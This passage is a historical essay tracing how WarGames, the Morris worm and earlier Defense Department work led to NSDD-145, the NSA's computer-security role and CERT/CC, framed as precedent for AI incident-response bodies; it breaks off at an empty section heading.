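# WarGames, the Morris worm and the first computer-security institutions, as precedents for AI incident response

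## Who was responsible for computer security before 1983?

People commonly credit two events of the 1980s with leading to the first American computer-security institutions. In June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. He asked his advisers whether such a break-in could happen. Fifteen months later he signed NSDD-145, a National Security Decision Directive (a written order that sets executive-branch policy without a vote of Congress). It gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role in federal computer security. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm, a program that copies itself between computers on a network without a person's help. It disabled machines across the Internet, and within two weeks the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, had agreed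 to fund the first computer emergency response team, CERT/CC.

WarGames and the Morris worm were both non-catastrophic shocks, meaning events that alarm decision-makers without large loss of life or lasting damage. They therefore interest people who want a body to deal with failures of AI systems and don't want to wait for a disaster to get one. Such a body would do incident response, which means detecting, containing and repairing a computer failure or attack, often across several organisations, and learning from it afterwards. Quite a lot of computer security was already in place by 1983, and whether the two shocks caused what came later depends a good deal on what that was.

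### Shared machines and telephone lines

Operators collected jobs into batches, and early computers mostly ran them one at a time. Weissman (1969), in *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*, recalled that sites had traditionally protected secrets by limiting access to the computer room and shielding the equipment so that eavesdroppers could not pick up its electromagnetic radiation. Between jobs, staff could erase sensitive material or take the tapes away.

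Time-sharing broke this arrangement. A time-sharing computer gives each user a short slice of processor time in turn, switching so quickly that users rarely notice one another. Different people's programs and data were now in one machine at once, and software had to keep them apart. A mistake in that software could expose one user's files to another.

Users also no longer had to be in the building. A modem turns data into tones that an ordinary telephone line can carry, so anyone with a terminal and a modem could call a computer that accepted dial-up connections if they had its number. The computer usually identified callers by a typed name and password.

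Networks made the problem harder because each computer had its own administrators, but an intruder or a faulty program could pass from one computer to the next. The ARPANET, which DARPA (then called ARPA) paid for, connected its first four sites in 1969 and let a user at one site work on a computer at another. On 1 January 1983 it switched to TCP/IP, a common set of rules that let separate networks exchange traffic, and the Internet grew from this. The Internet had a few hundred host computers in 1983 and more than fifty thousand by the autumn of 1988.

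### Ware's warning and the 1970 report

Specialists foresaw much of this. Willis Ware, a computer engineer at the RAND Corporation who would later advise the screenwriters of *WarGames*, organised a session on the subject at a computer conference in Atlantic City in April 1967. *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware, 1967) listed the vulnerabilities in each part of a shared computer, meaning the flaws that let someone make a system do what its owner has not allowed. Wiretappers could listen in on the lines. An operator could replace the program that supervised the machine with a rigged copy, and a maintenance engineer could rewire the circuits to bypass the protections while seeming to work normally. A clever user could alter the software from a terminal. Ware thought people should expect deliberate attempts to break into both military and commercial systems, and he doubted that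 the permanent passwords then common in universities would be secure enough.

Another paper from the same conference, *A brief description of privacy measures in the Multics operating system* (1967), described an early attempt at a defence. Multics, a time-sharing system under development at MIT, kept its audit records in a form that would be very hard for one or two people to destroy unnoticed. The paper made only modest claims about the prospects, since it concerned "systems that are still not fully comprehended".

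Ware's more lasting question was about authority. Classified information had federal rules, penalties and a security officer at each site to apply them. For everything else, which Ware called the "privacy" side of the problem, there was little of this. A businessman who bought a time-sharing system had to take the manufacturer's word that it was safe, and could not tell whether the manufacturer had left itself a secret way in. Ware suggested that the private side might need some organisation for monitoring and enforcement. He also raised the idea of an agency, set up by industry, that would keep track of major computing installations and so know where a large attack might come from. It would have worked across organisations, but its job was to watch for attackers, and Ware gave it no role in helping their victims.

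A contractor in St. Louis soon asked the Defense Department for permission to sell spare time on its mainframe to local businesses, which would connect over remote terminals. The contractor used the same machine for classified work on a fighter aircraft, and the department had no policy that covered the request. ARPA formed a task force in October 1967 with Ware as chairman. Its findings appeared in February 1970 as the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, now usually called the Ware report.

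In its main conclusion, the task force distinguished between closed and open environments. In a closed environment, every user has a security clearance and works at a guarded terminal over protected lines, and the task force believed existing technology could make such a system acceptably secure. An open environment also admits uncleared users at unguarded terminals over ordinary lines, and the task force said existing technology could not make such a system acceptably secure. It advised keeping classified or sensitive information out of open systems unless the owner could accept a significant risk of accidental disclosure.

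The Defense Science Board reasoned that operating systems were too large to test under every set of conditions, so they would always have loopholes that their designers had not foreseen and that an attacker could look for. Some attacks would not need that skill. If every access code is a four-digit number, the Board observed, an intruder can try four-digit numbers until one opens a file.

The task force asked the department to relax the rules that kept shared systems out of classified work, since people could learn to secure such machines only by running them. It also asked for interim standards, a research programme and a "technical agent" to work out how to certify systems as secure and then certify them. The covering memorandum said the agent was needed immediately but would be hard to create quickly. It suggested using either an existing agency with the skills, such as the NSA, or a new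 body that a contractor would run for all the armed services.

The agent arrived eleven years later. Secrecy cannot have helped. The department had classified the report as Confidential, so most civilian agencies and companies could not read it until after DARPA declassified it in 1975. RAND reissued it in 1979 for that reason. Ware (1980) recalled in *Security and Privacy in the 80s* that progress was very slow into the 1970s outside a few defence installations. By his account, the commercial world began to worry only after some fires, some bombings and a few incidents in which sprinklers drenched the computers.

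### The division of labour around 1980

Officials at the time treated communications security and computer security as separate fields. Communications security protects messages in transit, and within government it was the job of the NSA, which also intercepts foreign communications. Computer security protects the machines that store and process information, and responsibility for it was much more scattered. The National Bureau of Standards, part of the Commerce Department, wrote computer standards for civilian agencies and brought specialists together. *Approaches to Privacy and Security in Computer Systems* (1974) contains the proceedings of the bureau's second conference on the subject. Otherwise, each agency was responsible for the machines it ran.

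Presidents focused on the communications half. Telephone companies sent many calls between towers by microwave radio, which anyone with a well-placed antenna could intercept, and the Soviet Union was doing so. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) note *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (2012) quotes an order from the last year of the Ford administration that told agencies to move classified traffic from microwave to cable in areas where the threat was confirmed. The order also asked for a plan, with the NSA's help, to protect private microwave links. Jimmy Carter took up the matter within weeks of his inauguration, in the March 1977 review memorandum *A National Integrated Telecommunications Protection Policy* (Carter 1977). The result was PD-24, a presidential directive titled "Telecommunications Protection Policy" and dated 16 November 1977 (FAS, *Presidential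 Directives (PD)*).

PD-24 divided the work between two departments. The State Department's *Minutes of a Special Coordination Committee Subcommittee Meeting* record how officials understood the split when they first met to carry it out, within about two months of the directive. The Secretary of Defense would protect the communication of classified government information and any unclassified government information that bore on national security. The Secretary of Commerce would handle the remaining unclassified government information and deal with private companies. Where the two roles overlapped, an interagency subcommittee under the president's science adviser would decide case by case. Nobody had yet defined which unclassified information bore on national security, so the subcommittee first asked the two departments to determine that.

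Some of the other problems recorded in those minutes recurred in the 1980s. The NSA's director reported that 11 telephone carriers and 17 defence contractors had received a secret briefing on the threat, but working-level staff at the telephone companies clearly knew nothing of it. The subcommittee agreed that secrecy was stifling frank discussion with business. Nobody had settled who would pay for the protection. Some also distrusted the NSA. It had given the National Bureau of Standards classified help with an encryption standard for public use, and outsiders were suspicious of the standard because the agency would not reveal how it had tested and strengthened the design.

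PD-24 covered telecommunications but not computers. The tasks in the declassified part of the State Department minutes concern telephone carriers, cables, radio links, encryption, and the purchase of real estate from which Communist governments might listen in. PD-24 therefore applied to a file on military supplies while it crossed a telephone line, but not once it was stored on a disk at the other end. The copy of NSDD-145 in the Reagan Library is broader, covering "automated information systems" as well as telecommunications.

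### The Computer Security Center and the Orange Book

The technical agent that Ware's task force had asked for in 1970 took shape in 1981, when the Deputy Secretary of Defense directed the NSA to set up the DoD Computer Security Center, later renamed the National Computer Security Center. In a November 1983 memorandum, the NSA's director told staff that the centre was an integral part of the agency and that the NSA had accepted a new mission alongside interception and communications security (NSA, 1983). He evidently felt that he had to press the point. He asked managers to give computer security the same dedication as the older missions, promised new internal rules on who was responsible for it, and said he expected the agency to apply good practice to the computers it bought.

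The centre's main idea addressed the businessman's problem from 1967. A buyer cannot tell whether a manufacturer's security claims are true, and has no practical way to inspect an operating system to find out. The government would therefore publish a scale of security requirements, and its evaluators would rate commercial products against it, so that agencies could ask for a given rating when they bought computers. The scale was the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover.

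The rating scale had four divisions, from D (lowest) to A (highest), with classes inside them. A product that did not qualify for a higher division got a D. In division C, the system let a file's owner decide who else could read it. Class C2 added individual logins and an audit trail, so that an investigator could trace an action to a person. In division B, the system also labeled each file with its sensitivity and refused access to users whose clearance did not fit the label, even if the owner wanted to allow it. Class A1 required the same functions as B3, the class just below it, but the manufacturer also had to provide, as evidence, a formal specification of the design and a verification that the design met it.

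The NSA had its computer-security mission, and nearly all of its rulebook, before *WarGames* was released. The Orange Book came out in August 1983, two months after the film, but Grace Nibaldi of the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor to the government, had published the plan for such ratings in October 1979, and a public draft of the criteria had been circulating since May 1982.

### Trouble beyond one installation

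A rating describes a product as it was when evaluated. Each site was responsible for choosing sensible passwords and deciding what to do if somebody broke in.

The Defense Science Board's 1970 report gave each installation a System Security Officer and required users to report any sign of tampering to that officer. If the computer detected a failure in its own protections, it was to stop exchanging information with users and check itself. If the error was temporary, the officer was to be notified and would then deliberately return the machine to service. If the fault persisted, the officer could either remove the faulty equipment or keep the system running with weakened controls. The board allowed the second option because an enemy who knew how to cause errors could otherwise shut down a military computer at will.

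This is thoughtful incident response, though not under that name, but it is confined to one installation. It involves the officer, the system's administrator and maintenance staff, and perhaps the head of the department that owns the machine. Even the Orange Book's class B3, which required a computer to detect signs of an imminent break-in and raise an alarm, directed the alarm to that computer's own security administrator. Such arrangements do little when the same problem appears at dozens of sites on the same night and the person who understands it works at only one of them.

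The National Bureau of Standards wrote standards, the Computer Security Center evaluated products, and the subcommittee under PD-24 set policy for telecommunications. None of these wider bodies had a mandate to take reports from several organisations in an emergency, work out a common fix and send it round. A computer manufacturer, a telephone company or a military network could still have had its own team or written plan for such a case before 1988 without any of these bodies recording it. CERT/CC's standing as the first team of its kind does not rule that out.

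## How did WarGames lead to NSDD-145, and would the directive have come without it?

*WarGames* opened across the United States on 3 June 1983. In the film, a teenager looking for unreleased computer games has his home computer dial one telephone number after another until it reaches a military computer. He thinks it belongs to a games company and starts a simulated nuclear war on it. The military computer keeps playing as if the war were real and brings the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) close to launching real missiles, until it learns from repeatedly playing against itself that nobody can win.

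The usual account of the film's effect on American policy comes from the journalist Fred Kaplan. In *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, Kaplan (2016) wrote that a question from Reagan set off fifteen months of memos and studies, which ended in NSDD-145. The article appeared in the *New York Times* shortly before his book *Dark Territory*, which tells the same story. Much of the account can be confirmed, but the most important step, from the president's question to the directive, is the least documented, and several declassified CIA files don't fit it well.

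### Ware and the screenwriters

Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes had been roommates at Yale and knew little about computers when they started writing *WarGames*, around 1979. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lasker recalled that the story came together once they learned that people connected computers over telephone lines. A hacker friend told them about demon-dialling, in which a computer calls every number in an area code and records which ones a modem answers, so that the hacker can call those back. They based much of the hero's behaviour on David Scott Lewis, a young hacker they got to know.

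They doubted that the trick would work on the armed forces, which they assumed kept their machines off the public telephone network. Lasker lived a few blocks from the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica and rang its public affairs office, which put him in touch with Willis Ware. Ware told the pair not to worry. Officially nobody could reach NORAD's computer from outside, he said, but some officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends, and anyone who dialled the right number could get in. According to Kaplan, Ware had helped to design the software for that computer.

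Ware, the engineer who chaired the 1970 task force, had endorsed the film's premise, and the Defense Department had had his warning for thirteen years before the president saw it dramatised. Kevin Bankston, a technology and privacy lawyer, concluded in the oral history that a Hollywood film had done more to push the issue upward than Ware's years of direct warnings. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this "The WarGames Effect". They are probably right that the film did more to get Reagan's attention. It is less clear whether the officials below him needed it, since Ware knew several of them and had sat on the NSA's scientific advisory board.

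### The screening and the question

Lasker also helped get the film to the president. The Reagans had often come to dinner at his parents' house when he was a boy. Shortly before the release, he spotted Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on the Santa Monica freeway, signalled that he would call her, and the next day arranged a screening through her office. The Reagan Library's list of films the couple watched shows that they saw *War Games* at Camp David on Saturday 4 June, their third film in three days, after *Return of the Jedi* and *The Star Chamber*.

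Mark Weinberg, then an assistant press secretary, was in the room and told MEL Magazine that the film was sobering. He said nobody wanted to speak first afterwards, until Nancy Reagan asked whether that could really happen. The president's doctor replied that it could, and that he had done it himself. He meant the scene in which the hero uses the ring top of a soda can to work a payphone, though the others took a moment to realise this.

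In Kaplan's account, Reagan was still thinking about the film on Wednesday 8 June, when he met his national-security advisers and sixteen members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. Partway through the meeting he put down his cue cards and asked whether anyone else had seen the film. None of them had, so he described the plot in detail while some of the lawmakers suppressed smiles. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey said he would look into it, and a week later he told the president that the problem was "much worse than you think".

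Vessey's staff had passed the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon official responsible for command, control, communications and intelligence. Latham, a former NSA analyst and an old friend of Ware's, didn't need to investigate. He knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he reasoned that both countries could one day do the same to the United States. Kaplan calls him the main author of NSDD-145.

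Other records support the outline of this account, but not the dialogue. The president's schedule for 8 June, also in the Reagan Library, lists an hour with congressional leaders of both parties at ten in the morning. Reagan (1983), in *Diary Entry*, noted that he reported to them on the Williamsburg summit and discussed the START negotiations on nuclear arms. Kaplan worked from interviews with participants and Reagan Library documents. He doesn't say which source supports which line, but the smiles, the exact words and Vessey's reply look like things that people remembered much later. The Los Angeles Times (1991) described what may be the same meeting, but put it two days after Reagan saw the film instead of four, and listed different guests: several Democratic congressmen who had backed the MX missile in return for a commitment to arms control. In both versions Reagan has cards to read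 from. Perhaps there were two meetings and he told the story at one or both.

A difference of two days either way doesn't affect the causal claim, but Vessey's return a week later matters because it connects an odd moment in a meeting to any action by the Pentagon. The schedule for 1 June 1983 in the Reagan Library (1983) has the actual times of meetings written beside the planned ones, so a similar sheet for the middle of the month should show whether the general came in.

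Reagan's question is also more ambiguous than Kaplan suggests, since "something like this" could mean the telephone call, the runaway computer or the near launch. Kaplan takes Reagan to be asking whether someone could break into the military's most sensitive computers. Weinberg remembers the president worrying about nuclear weapons, and thinks the film reinforced his wish to be rid of them. An article in The Washington Times (2018) similarly connects the film with Reagan's fear of an accidental launch and his support for the Strategic Defense Initiative, his programme to shoot down missiles. Weinberg firmly denies that films changed Reagan's policy towards the Soviet Union, but grants that this one stayed on his mind. Latham, whose job was communications, answered the part about break-ins.

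### The 414s, the House and the computer-crime laws

The film also drew public attention. In the press coverage, which the media scholar Stephanie Schulte has studied, reporters kept asking whether a real teenager could do what the hero did. By late summer, the FBI had identified a group of young men in Milwaukee who called themselves the 414s, after the local area code. During 1982 and 1983 they had used home computers, modems and easily guessed passwords to get into dozens of machines, including some at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and the Memorial Sloan-Kettering cancer hospital in New York. *Newsweek* put one of them, seventeen-year-old Neal Patrick, on its cover of 5 September. On 26 September he testified before a House science subcommittee, whose members also watched a few minutes of *WarGames*.

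This led to legislation, and the film's part in it is fairly well documented. Bankston notes that committees screened clips at key hearings and that lawmakers described the film as a realistic picture of the threat. On 12 October 1984, less than four weeks after he signed NSDD-145, Reagan signed a large crime bill that contained the first federal computer break-in offences. These covered only people who broke in to obtain classified information or financial records, or who used or tampered with government computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 added fraud, damage to data and trafficking in passwords, and prosecutors later used it against Robert Morris.

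Even so, Congress was already considering computer-crime legislation before WarGames. Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced a federal bill in 1977, but neither it nor its successors had passed. After 1983 members had a story that most voters knew and a culprit willing to testify, and this seems to have sped up the legislation. The hearings give some evidence for that, since a committee played a clip from the film before discussing a bill, which suggests that the film was part of its reasoning.

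The executive branch has released nothing as explicit about NSDD-145. The closest thing is a memorandum of 9 November 1983 in which the NSA's director told his staff to take computer security seriously. He opened with the "recent media focus" on the subject and called the publicity an opportune time to reaffirm a mission the agency had accepted two years earlier. According to a note at the foot of the memorandum, it completed a task from an internal decision on responsibilities for computer security. The director therefore had to send something like it anyway, and the publicity gave him a good way to introduce it.

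### Computers in, out and in again

In August 1983 a small group began to rewrite PD-24, Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. A CIA file, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), contains a draft of the new directive and the routing sheet, titled "Revision of PD/NSC-24", that accompanied it to the agency's deputy director on 7 September. Ken de Graffenreid, of the National Security Council staff, had convened the group. Members received a draft prepared by the NSA at their first meeting, on 29 August, and the draft in the file at their second, on 6 September. They came from the Defense, Commerce and Treasury Departments, the NSA and the CIA, and already served on the staff of the interagency committee on communications security.

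The CIA official who filled in the routing sheet warned that including automated information systems significantly changed the directive's scope, and that the NSA's new role was controversial. The official also complained that the White House had issued NSDD-97, a directive on national-security telecommunications from earlier in 1983, without adequately coordinating with the departments it affected, and wanted to avoid a repeat.

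The draft's provisions explain the alarm. Agencies would have to secure every system that generated, stored, processed or transmitted classified information in electrical form. They would also have to protect, in proportion to the risk, other government-derived information whose loss could harm the national interest or the rights of Americans. The draft defined automated information systems to include computers, word processors and associated equipment. The Secretary of Defense would be executive agent, acting for the whole government, and the NSA's director would carry out the Secretary's duties. The draft would encourage private companies but not require anything of them.

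Under one sentence of the draft, the Commerce Department, through the National Bureau of Standards, would issue whatever civilian security standards the NSA's director approved and cleared for release. Under PD-24, Commerce had itself been executive agent for unclassified information with no bearing on national security.

CIA staff went through the proposal line by line in an undated table, *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24*. They wrote that removing Commerce would severely curtail the role of the Bureau of Standards. They questioned whether a military agency could properly concern itself with private information, and wanted the Attorney General to look into it. Many of their other worries were about offices and budgets. They thought word processors were spreading so fast that a Defense Secretary with authority over them would have authority over all government information processing.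 They also worried that agencies might lose the right to buy their own machines and that the NSA would judge whether their systems were secure.

The CIA got its way at first. According to an internal slip of 7 February 1984, in another CIA (1983) file, the deputy director had succeeded in "turning that around", and the drafters had produced a version that covered only communications security. His office sent comments on a draft to Walter Deeley, the NSA's deputy director for communications security, on 13 December 1983. The draft directive that people now credit to *WarGames* therefore left out computers for some weeks around the end of 1983.

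On 6 February a CIA official learned that the NSA had written a new draft that restored "all the things we were against in the earlier version". The slip's author noted that somebody at the National Security Council "named Poindexter" had signed it. (John Poindexter later became Reagan's national security adviser.) One colleague thought the new version might not be too bad for the CIA philosophically if it put more controls on the Defense Secretary and the NSA's director. Late the next afternoon the chairman of the intelligence agencies' security committee telephoned to ask if the CIA wanted to raise the matter at a meeting the following day. The CIA declined, partly because its response wasn't ready, and the chairman said he would get another agency to do it.

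By 7 February, the CIA (1984) had listed its objections to the new draft. Most repeated earlier ones, but one concerned the balance of votes. On the existing committee, the NSA was one of ten equal members under an assistant secretary of defense and could not unduly influence national standards. The new draft made the NSA's director "National Manager" for the whole field, and the CIA wanted that title removed. The CIA also complained that the drafters had strayed far from the original objectives. It gave the example of a group under PD-24 that reviewed property purchases by Communist governments for their use in eavesdropping. The new draft limited that group to giving advice.

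A further draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, is undated. Its paragraph numbers mostly match those in the CIA's February objections, so it probably dates from about then or a little later.

| | PD-24 (1977) | September 1983 draft (CIA) | Later draft (White House) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Outside its scope | All automated information systems | All automated information systems, starting with those linked to telecommunications |
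| Civilian security standards | Commerce is executive agent for unclassified information unrelated to national security | Bureau of Standards issues what the NSA's director approves | Bureau of Standards issues what the NSA's director approves |
| NSA's director | One vote among ten on the communications-security committee | Carries out the Defense Secretary's duties as executive agent | The same, with the title of National Manager |
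| Chair of the working committee | An assistant secretary of defense | Chosen by a senior steering group | A representative of the Secretary of Defense |

The most interesting change concerns links to telecommunications. Computers were still covered, but the new bodies would concentrate at first on those that somebody could reach over a line. That is the danger in the film, but it is also what one would expect from communications specialists extending their field by one step. The reason they gave in the draft was that telecommunications and computing were becoming hard to tell apart. They planned separate subcommittees for the two and added that the immaturity of one technology should not hold up feasible work on the other. Presumably someone had argued that computer security was not ready for a national policy.

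The CIA won two concessions in the quarrel. The senior steering group would follow the Director of Central Intelligence's policies on intelligence sources and methods, and the drafters now promised that they did not intend to add new reviews to computer purchases. The later draft did not weaken the provisions on civilian standards. It specified that the standards would bind only federal agencies but should be written so that private industry could adopt them voluntarily.

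Reagan signed NSDD-145 on 17 September 1984. The signed directive has the later draft's title, and its scope includes computers. Kaplan quotes its phrase "highly susceptible to interception, unauthorized electronic access" and presents it as a prescient remark about the first laptops and other new devices. Most of the phrase was already in the September 1983 draft, where it applied to telecommunications and information systems in general.

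### What was already moving

Nobody in these CIA papers mentions the film, the president's question or General Vessey, which is weak evidence against the film's influence. Officials defending their budgets on a routing slip had no particular reason to record where a proposal came from, and an order to act on the president's question could have reached de Graffenreid without the CIA seeing it. There was quite a lot of activity before 4 June, which is better evidence.

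The NSA had had its computer-security centre since 1981. The CIA's director had his own project, which *Reports on Computer Security for SCI-Handling Systems* (1985), a CIA memorandum with attached studies, dates to April 1983. SCI stands for sensitive compartmented information, which comes from the most closely held intelligence sources. The project team assessed the "critical" computers that held it, and by January 1985 the director intended to make a set of safeguards compulsory on thirteen of them by the end of the 1986 fiscal year. The safeguards supplemented a policy on intelligence information in computers and networks dated 4 January 1983, five months before the film. A panel of technical advisers told the director to start by bringing installed systems up to the rules that contractors already had to follow, such as proper password management, rather than wait for clever technology.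 Latham and de Graffenreid were on the memorandum's distribution list.

The CIA resisted including computers in the directive mainly because it was running its own programme and did not want the NSA to take it over, rather than because it doubted the danger.

NSDD-97 also suggests that the directive would have come without the film. The White House issued it between mid-April and early September 1983, judging by its place in the numbered series, so it may have come before or after *WarGames*. It covered national-security telecommunications in general, which the film is unlikely to have inspired. The September draft of the new directive required the steering group to work with the group that oversaw telecommunications, and the later draft required it to coordinate its policies with NSDD-97 by name. The two directives look like a pair, one for the networks and one for their security. The administration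 was also working through Carter's directives, and would have got to PD-24 eventually. The Reagan Library's *Executive Secretariat, NSC*, a guide to its files on these directives, lists two titled "Disposition of Presidential Directives", one from Reagan's first year and one from early 1984.

Soviet espionage is another possible cause. In July 1984 NSA technicians found bugs inside IBM typewriters from the American embassy in Moscow, which let the Soviets read what the staff typed. Deeley, who had received the CIA's comments on the draft, was in charge of the search. The drafters had included word processors by September 1983, and the NSA restored the computers in February 1984, so the discovery came too late to explain either decision. It may have helped in the last two months, because it showed why office machines needed guarding as well as telephone lines.

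### Three ways to read the sequence

New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) makes the most confident case that the film caused the directive. Bankston says that no other film or text has had a more direct impact on American cybersecurity policy. The timing fits, since the administration had left PD-24 in place for two and a half years, and the group that rewrote it first met twelve weeks after the screening. The draft included computers by the group's second meeting. There is also a plausible link between Reagan's question and the group, which was made up of staff from a committee chaired by an assistant secretary of defense. If the CIA's description of that post and Kaplan's description of Latham are both right, Latham, who answered Reagan's question, was already the committee's chair.

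The CIA's deputy director had computers taken out of the directive within six months, which is hard to explain if officials understood it as the president's answer to a question about computers. He could do this because they treated the text as a revision of a communications policy, in which computers were an optional and contested addition. The drafts also describe a different threat from the film's, namely foreign intelligence services, with terrorists and criminals mentioned as others who could use the same technology. They don't mention curious teenagers, and they contain nothing about nuclear command or keeping people in control of launches, which is what Weinberg thinks had impressed Reagan. Lewis, the hacker, believes the film led both superpowers to take weapons offline and put more people in the loop, but neither draft contains such measures.

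The papers better support a more modest claim, that the film sped up or widened a revision that would have come anyway. Some replacement for PD-24 was very likely by the end of Reagan's presidency. It would probably have mentioned computers, since the drafters were right that computing and telecommunications were merging and the NSA had a computer security centre to protect. It seems uncertain whether the directive would have put all federal computers, and the civilian standards for them, under the NSA. Powerful opponents had defeated that part once, but it came back in February 1984 with a signature from the National Security Council. The president's questions about computers and eight months of headlines about hackers would have made that signature easier to get. If the film changed the outcome, it probably did so by helping that part get through. But this is a guess about Poindexter's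 reasons, which no released paper gives.

The film may also have given officials a story for what they already wanted. The NSA's director practically admits this in his memorandum about the opportune time. Kaplan tells the story as one of the film's influence, but his own evidence leans this way too. Vessey could answer within a week, and the drafters could write in such detail, because a small group of scientists and officials had been worrying about the problem for more than a decade. Latham and the NSA already had a diagnosis and a view about which agency should be in charge. This reading is largely compatible with the previous one, because people who have a plan can use a good story to make a revision faster or wider.

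The film deserves less credit for the directive's speed than the phrase "fifteen months later" implies. The NSA had a full draft within three months of the screening, and most of the remaining year was spent on the argument over computers and the NSA's authority. Reagan's interest may have helped start or settle that argument, but it did not keep it short.

Whatever de Graffenreid wrote or received when he convened the group in August 1983 could do a lot to decide between these readings. If the reason given for the work was the president's question to Vessey, Kaplan's sequence stands. If the request was only for an update of PD-24 to go with NSDD-97, and computers first appear in the draft that the NSA brought to the meeting on 29 August, then extending the policy to computers was the NSA's idea and the film at most helped to win support for it. A plan dated before 4 June 1983 to revise PD-24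 to cover computers would rule out the film as the origin. Such papers may well exist, since the Reagan Library's files on individual directives often contain drafts, action plans and background memos, according to its guide. As of January 2025, the guide listed the folders for both NSDD-97 and NSDD-145 as closed, though anyone may request them under the Freedom of Information Act.

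## What did NSDD-145 set up, and why did Congress reverse part of it?

NSDD-145, which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984, put four layers of authority over the government's telecommunications and computers. Cabinet officials supervised the work, an interagency committee wrote the detailed policies, the Secretary of Defense carried them out, and the director of the NSA acted for the Secretary in most things. Congress removed unclassified civilian systems from this structure a little over three years later, but much of the rest still exists.

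### The layers of the directive

The president's national security adviser chaired the top layer, the Systems Security Steering Group. Its other members were the Secretaries of State, the Treasury and Defense, the Attorney General, the budget director and the Director of Central Intelligence. The Secretary of Commerce had no seat, although the National Bureau of Standards was part of his department. The group reviewed agencies' security budgets and how well they protected classified and sensitive information, and it reported to the president. It also had to identify kinds of sensitive information outside the government whose loss could harm national security, but could only recommend how to protect them.

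The National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee (NTISSC) sat below it, writing operating policies for all agencies and reporting once a year on the state of their security. Donald Latham of the Pentagon chaired it. Defence and intelligence bodies held twelve of its 22 votes and civilian agencies held ten, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's report on the bill, *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987). The NSA had only one vote, but its staff also formed the core of the permanent secretariat. In a committee of that size, the people who draft the papers often have more influence than one vote would give them.

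The Secretary of Defense was already Executive Agent for communications security, and Reagan extended that role to computers. He could set minimum security standards, buy protective equipment for agencies and contractors, and sign the committee's policies into effect. He had to follow the policies of the two bodies above him, and his authority over research covered only the protection of national-security information.

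The NSA's director, as National Manager, had the most detailed powers. He could examine government systems for weaknesses, run a technical centre to evaluate and certify them, review agencies' security budgets each year, and ask agency heads for the information he needed. He was also executive secretary to the Steering Group, so he or his staff were involved at every level of the structure.

His powers over other agencies were limited. He needed an agency head's consent to examine the agency's facilities, and he had to inform the head before monitoring official communications. He could not collect information about an agency's operations for purposes outside the directive. Agency heads remained responsible for securing their own systems, and existing privacy law still applied.

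The signed text also differs from the drafts on civilian standards. The Steering Group, not the NSA's director, approves the Bureau of Standards' computer-security standards, and the director keeps that role only for the separate telecommunications standards. This looks like a late concession to the civilian side, though another paragraph still says the director approves "all standards" for the security of computers and telecommunications. James Burrows, who ran the Bureau's computing institute, told Congress in October 1985 that the directive could be slightly confusing about who was in control.

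### The claim about private computers

People sometimes describe NSDD-145 as putting the NSA in charge of the nation's computers, including those in businesses and homes. The privacy organisation EPIC makes a milder claim on its web page *Computer Security Act of 1987*, writing that Reagan gave the NSA control over all government systems with sensitive but unclassified information, and that a later policy by John Poindexter extended the agency's authority to systems outside the government.

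Both versions are wrong about private machines. Under the directive, companies whose information mattered to national security were to be "encouraged, advised, and, where appropriate, assisted" in protecting it, but no official could compel them. The directive doesn't mention home computers. "Control" is too strong even for government systems, because the NSA needed an agency head's permission to examine them.

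Still, some people at the NSA seem to have read the directive almost as broadly as its critics did. EPIC quotes a memorandum by Clinton Brooks, a special assistant to the NSA's director, who wrote that the agency had "engineered" NSDD-145 through the administration and that it made the NSA's director responsible for the security of all American information systems. Brooks was writing after the fact and may have exaggerated his agency's success, but his account fits the drafting history in the CIA files.

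Critics had good reasons to worry about the directive, even though it gave the NSA little formal power over them. Reagan had defined "sensitive" information only by the harm its loss might do to national security. According to the directive, a great deal of unclassified material could do such harm if a foreign service pieced enough of it together. The directive also listed private systems as possible targets, and NTISSC was to identify the important ones. Companies that wanted to sell computers to the government would follow federal standards whether or not the law required it. Because the arrangement rested on a presidential order, the same small group of officials could widen it without asking Congress.

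### What the new committees did

The technical centre that the National Manager was supposed to run already existed at the NSA. It was renamed the National Computer Security Center and served civilian agencies as well as the armed forces. Robert Brotzman, its head, told Congress in October 1985 that the centre helped agencies and contractors that had sensitive data to develop secure systems. By 1987 its staff had compiled a database of computer-security courses and were preparing training packages on tape and film, which would cost much less per student than classroom teaching. They estimated that a person needed two to three years of training to evaluate a product's security.

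The Steering Group attracted much more attention with NTISSP No. 2, a policy of 29 October 1986. Poindexter, who by then chaired the group as national security adviser, sent it to the heads of departments and agencies for immediate use (Poindexter 1986, *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information*).

NSDD-145 had defined sensitive information as information whose loss could harm national security. Poindexter widened this to information whose disclosure, loss, misuse, alteration or destruction could harm national security "or other Federal Government interests". He listed economic, financial, industrial, agricultural, technological and law-enforcement information among those interests, added private or commercial information that citizens had given to the government, and stated that the list was not exhaustive. Raymond Kammer, deputy director of the Bureau of Standards,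 told Congress that the definition covered any data that anyone would spend money on.

Otherwise it was a fairly ordinary management policy. Each agency head would decide which of the agency's information was sensitive, find the systems that handled it and pay to protect them. The National Manager would help on request. The policy applied to executive agencies and their contractors. EPIC is therefore right that it could affect machines outside the government, but only those on which contractors handled this information.

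### Visits to the database companies

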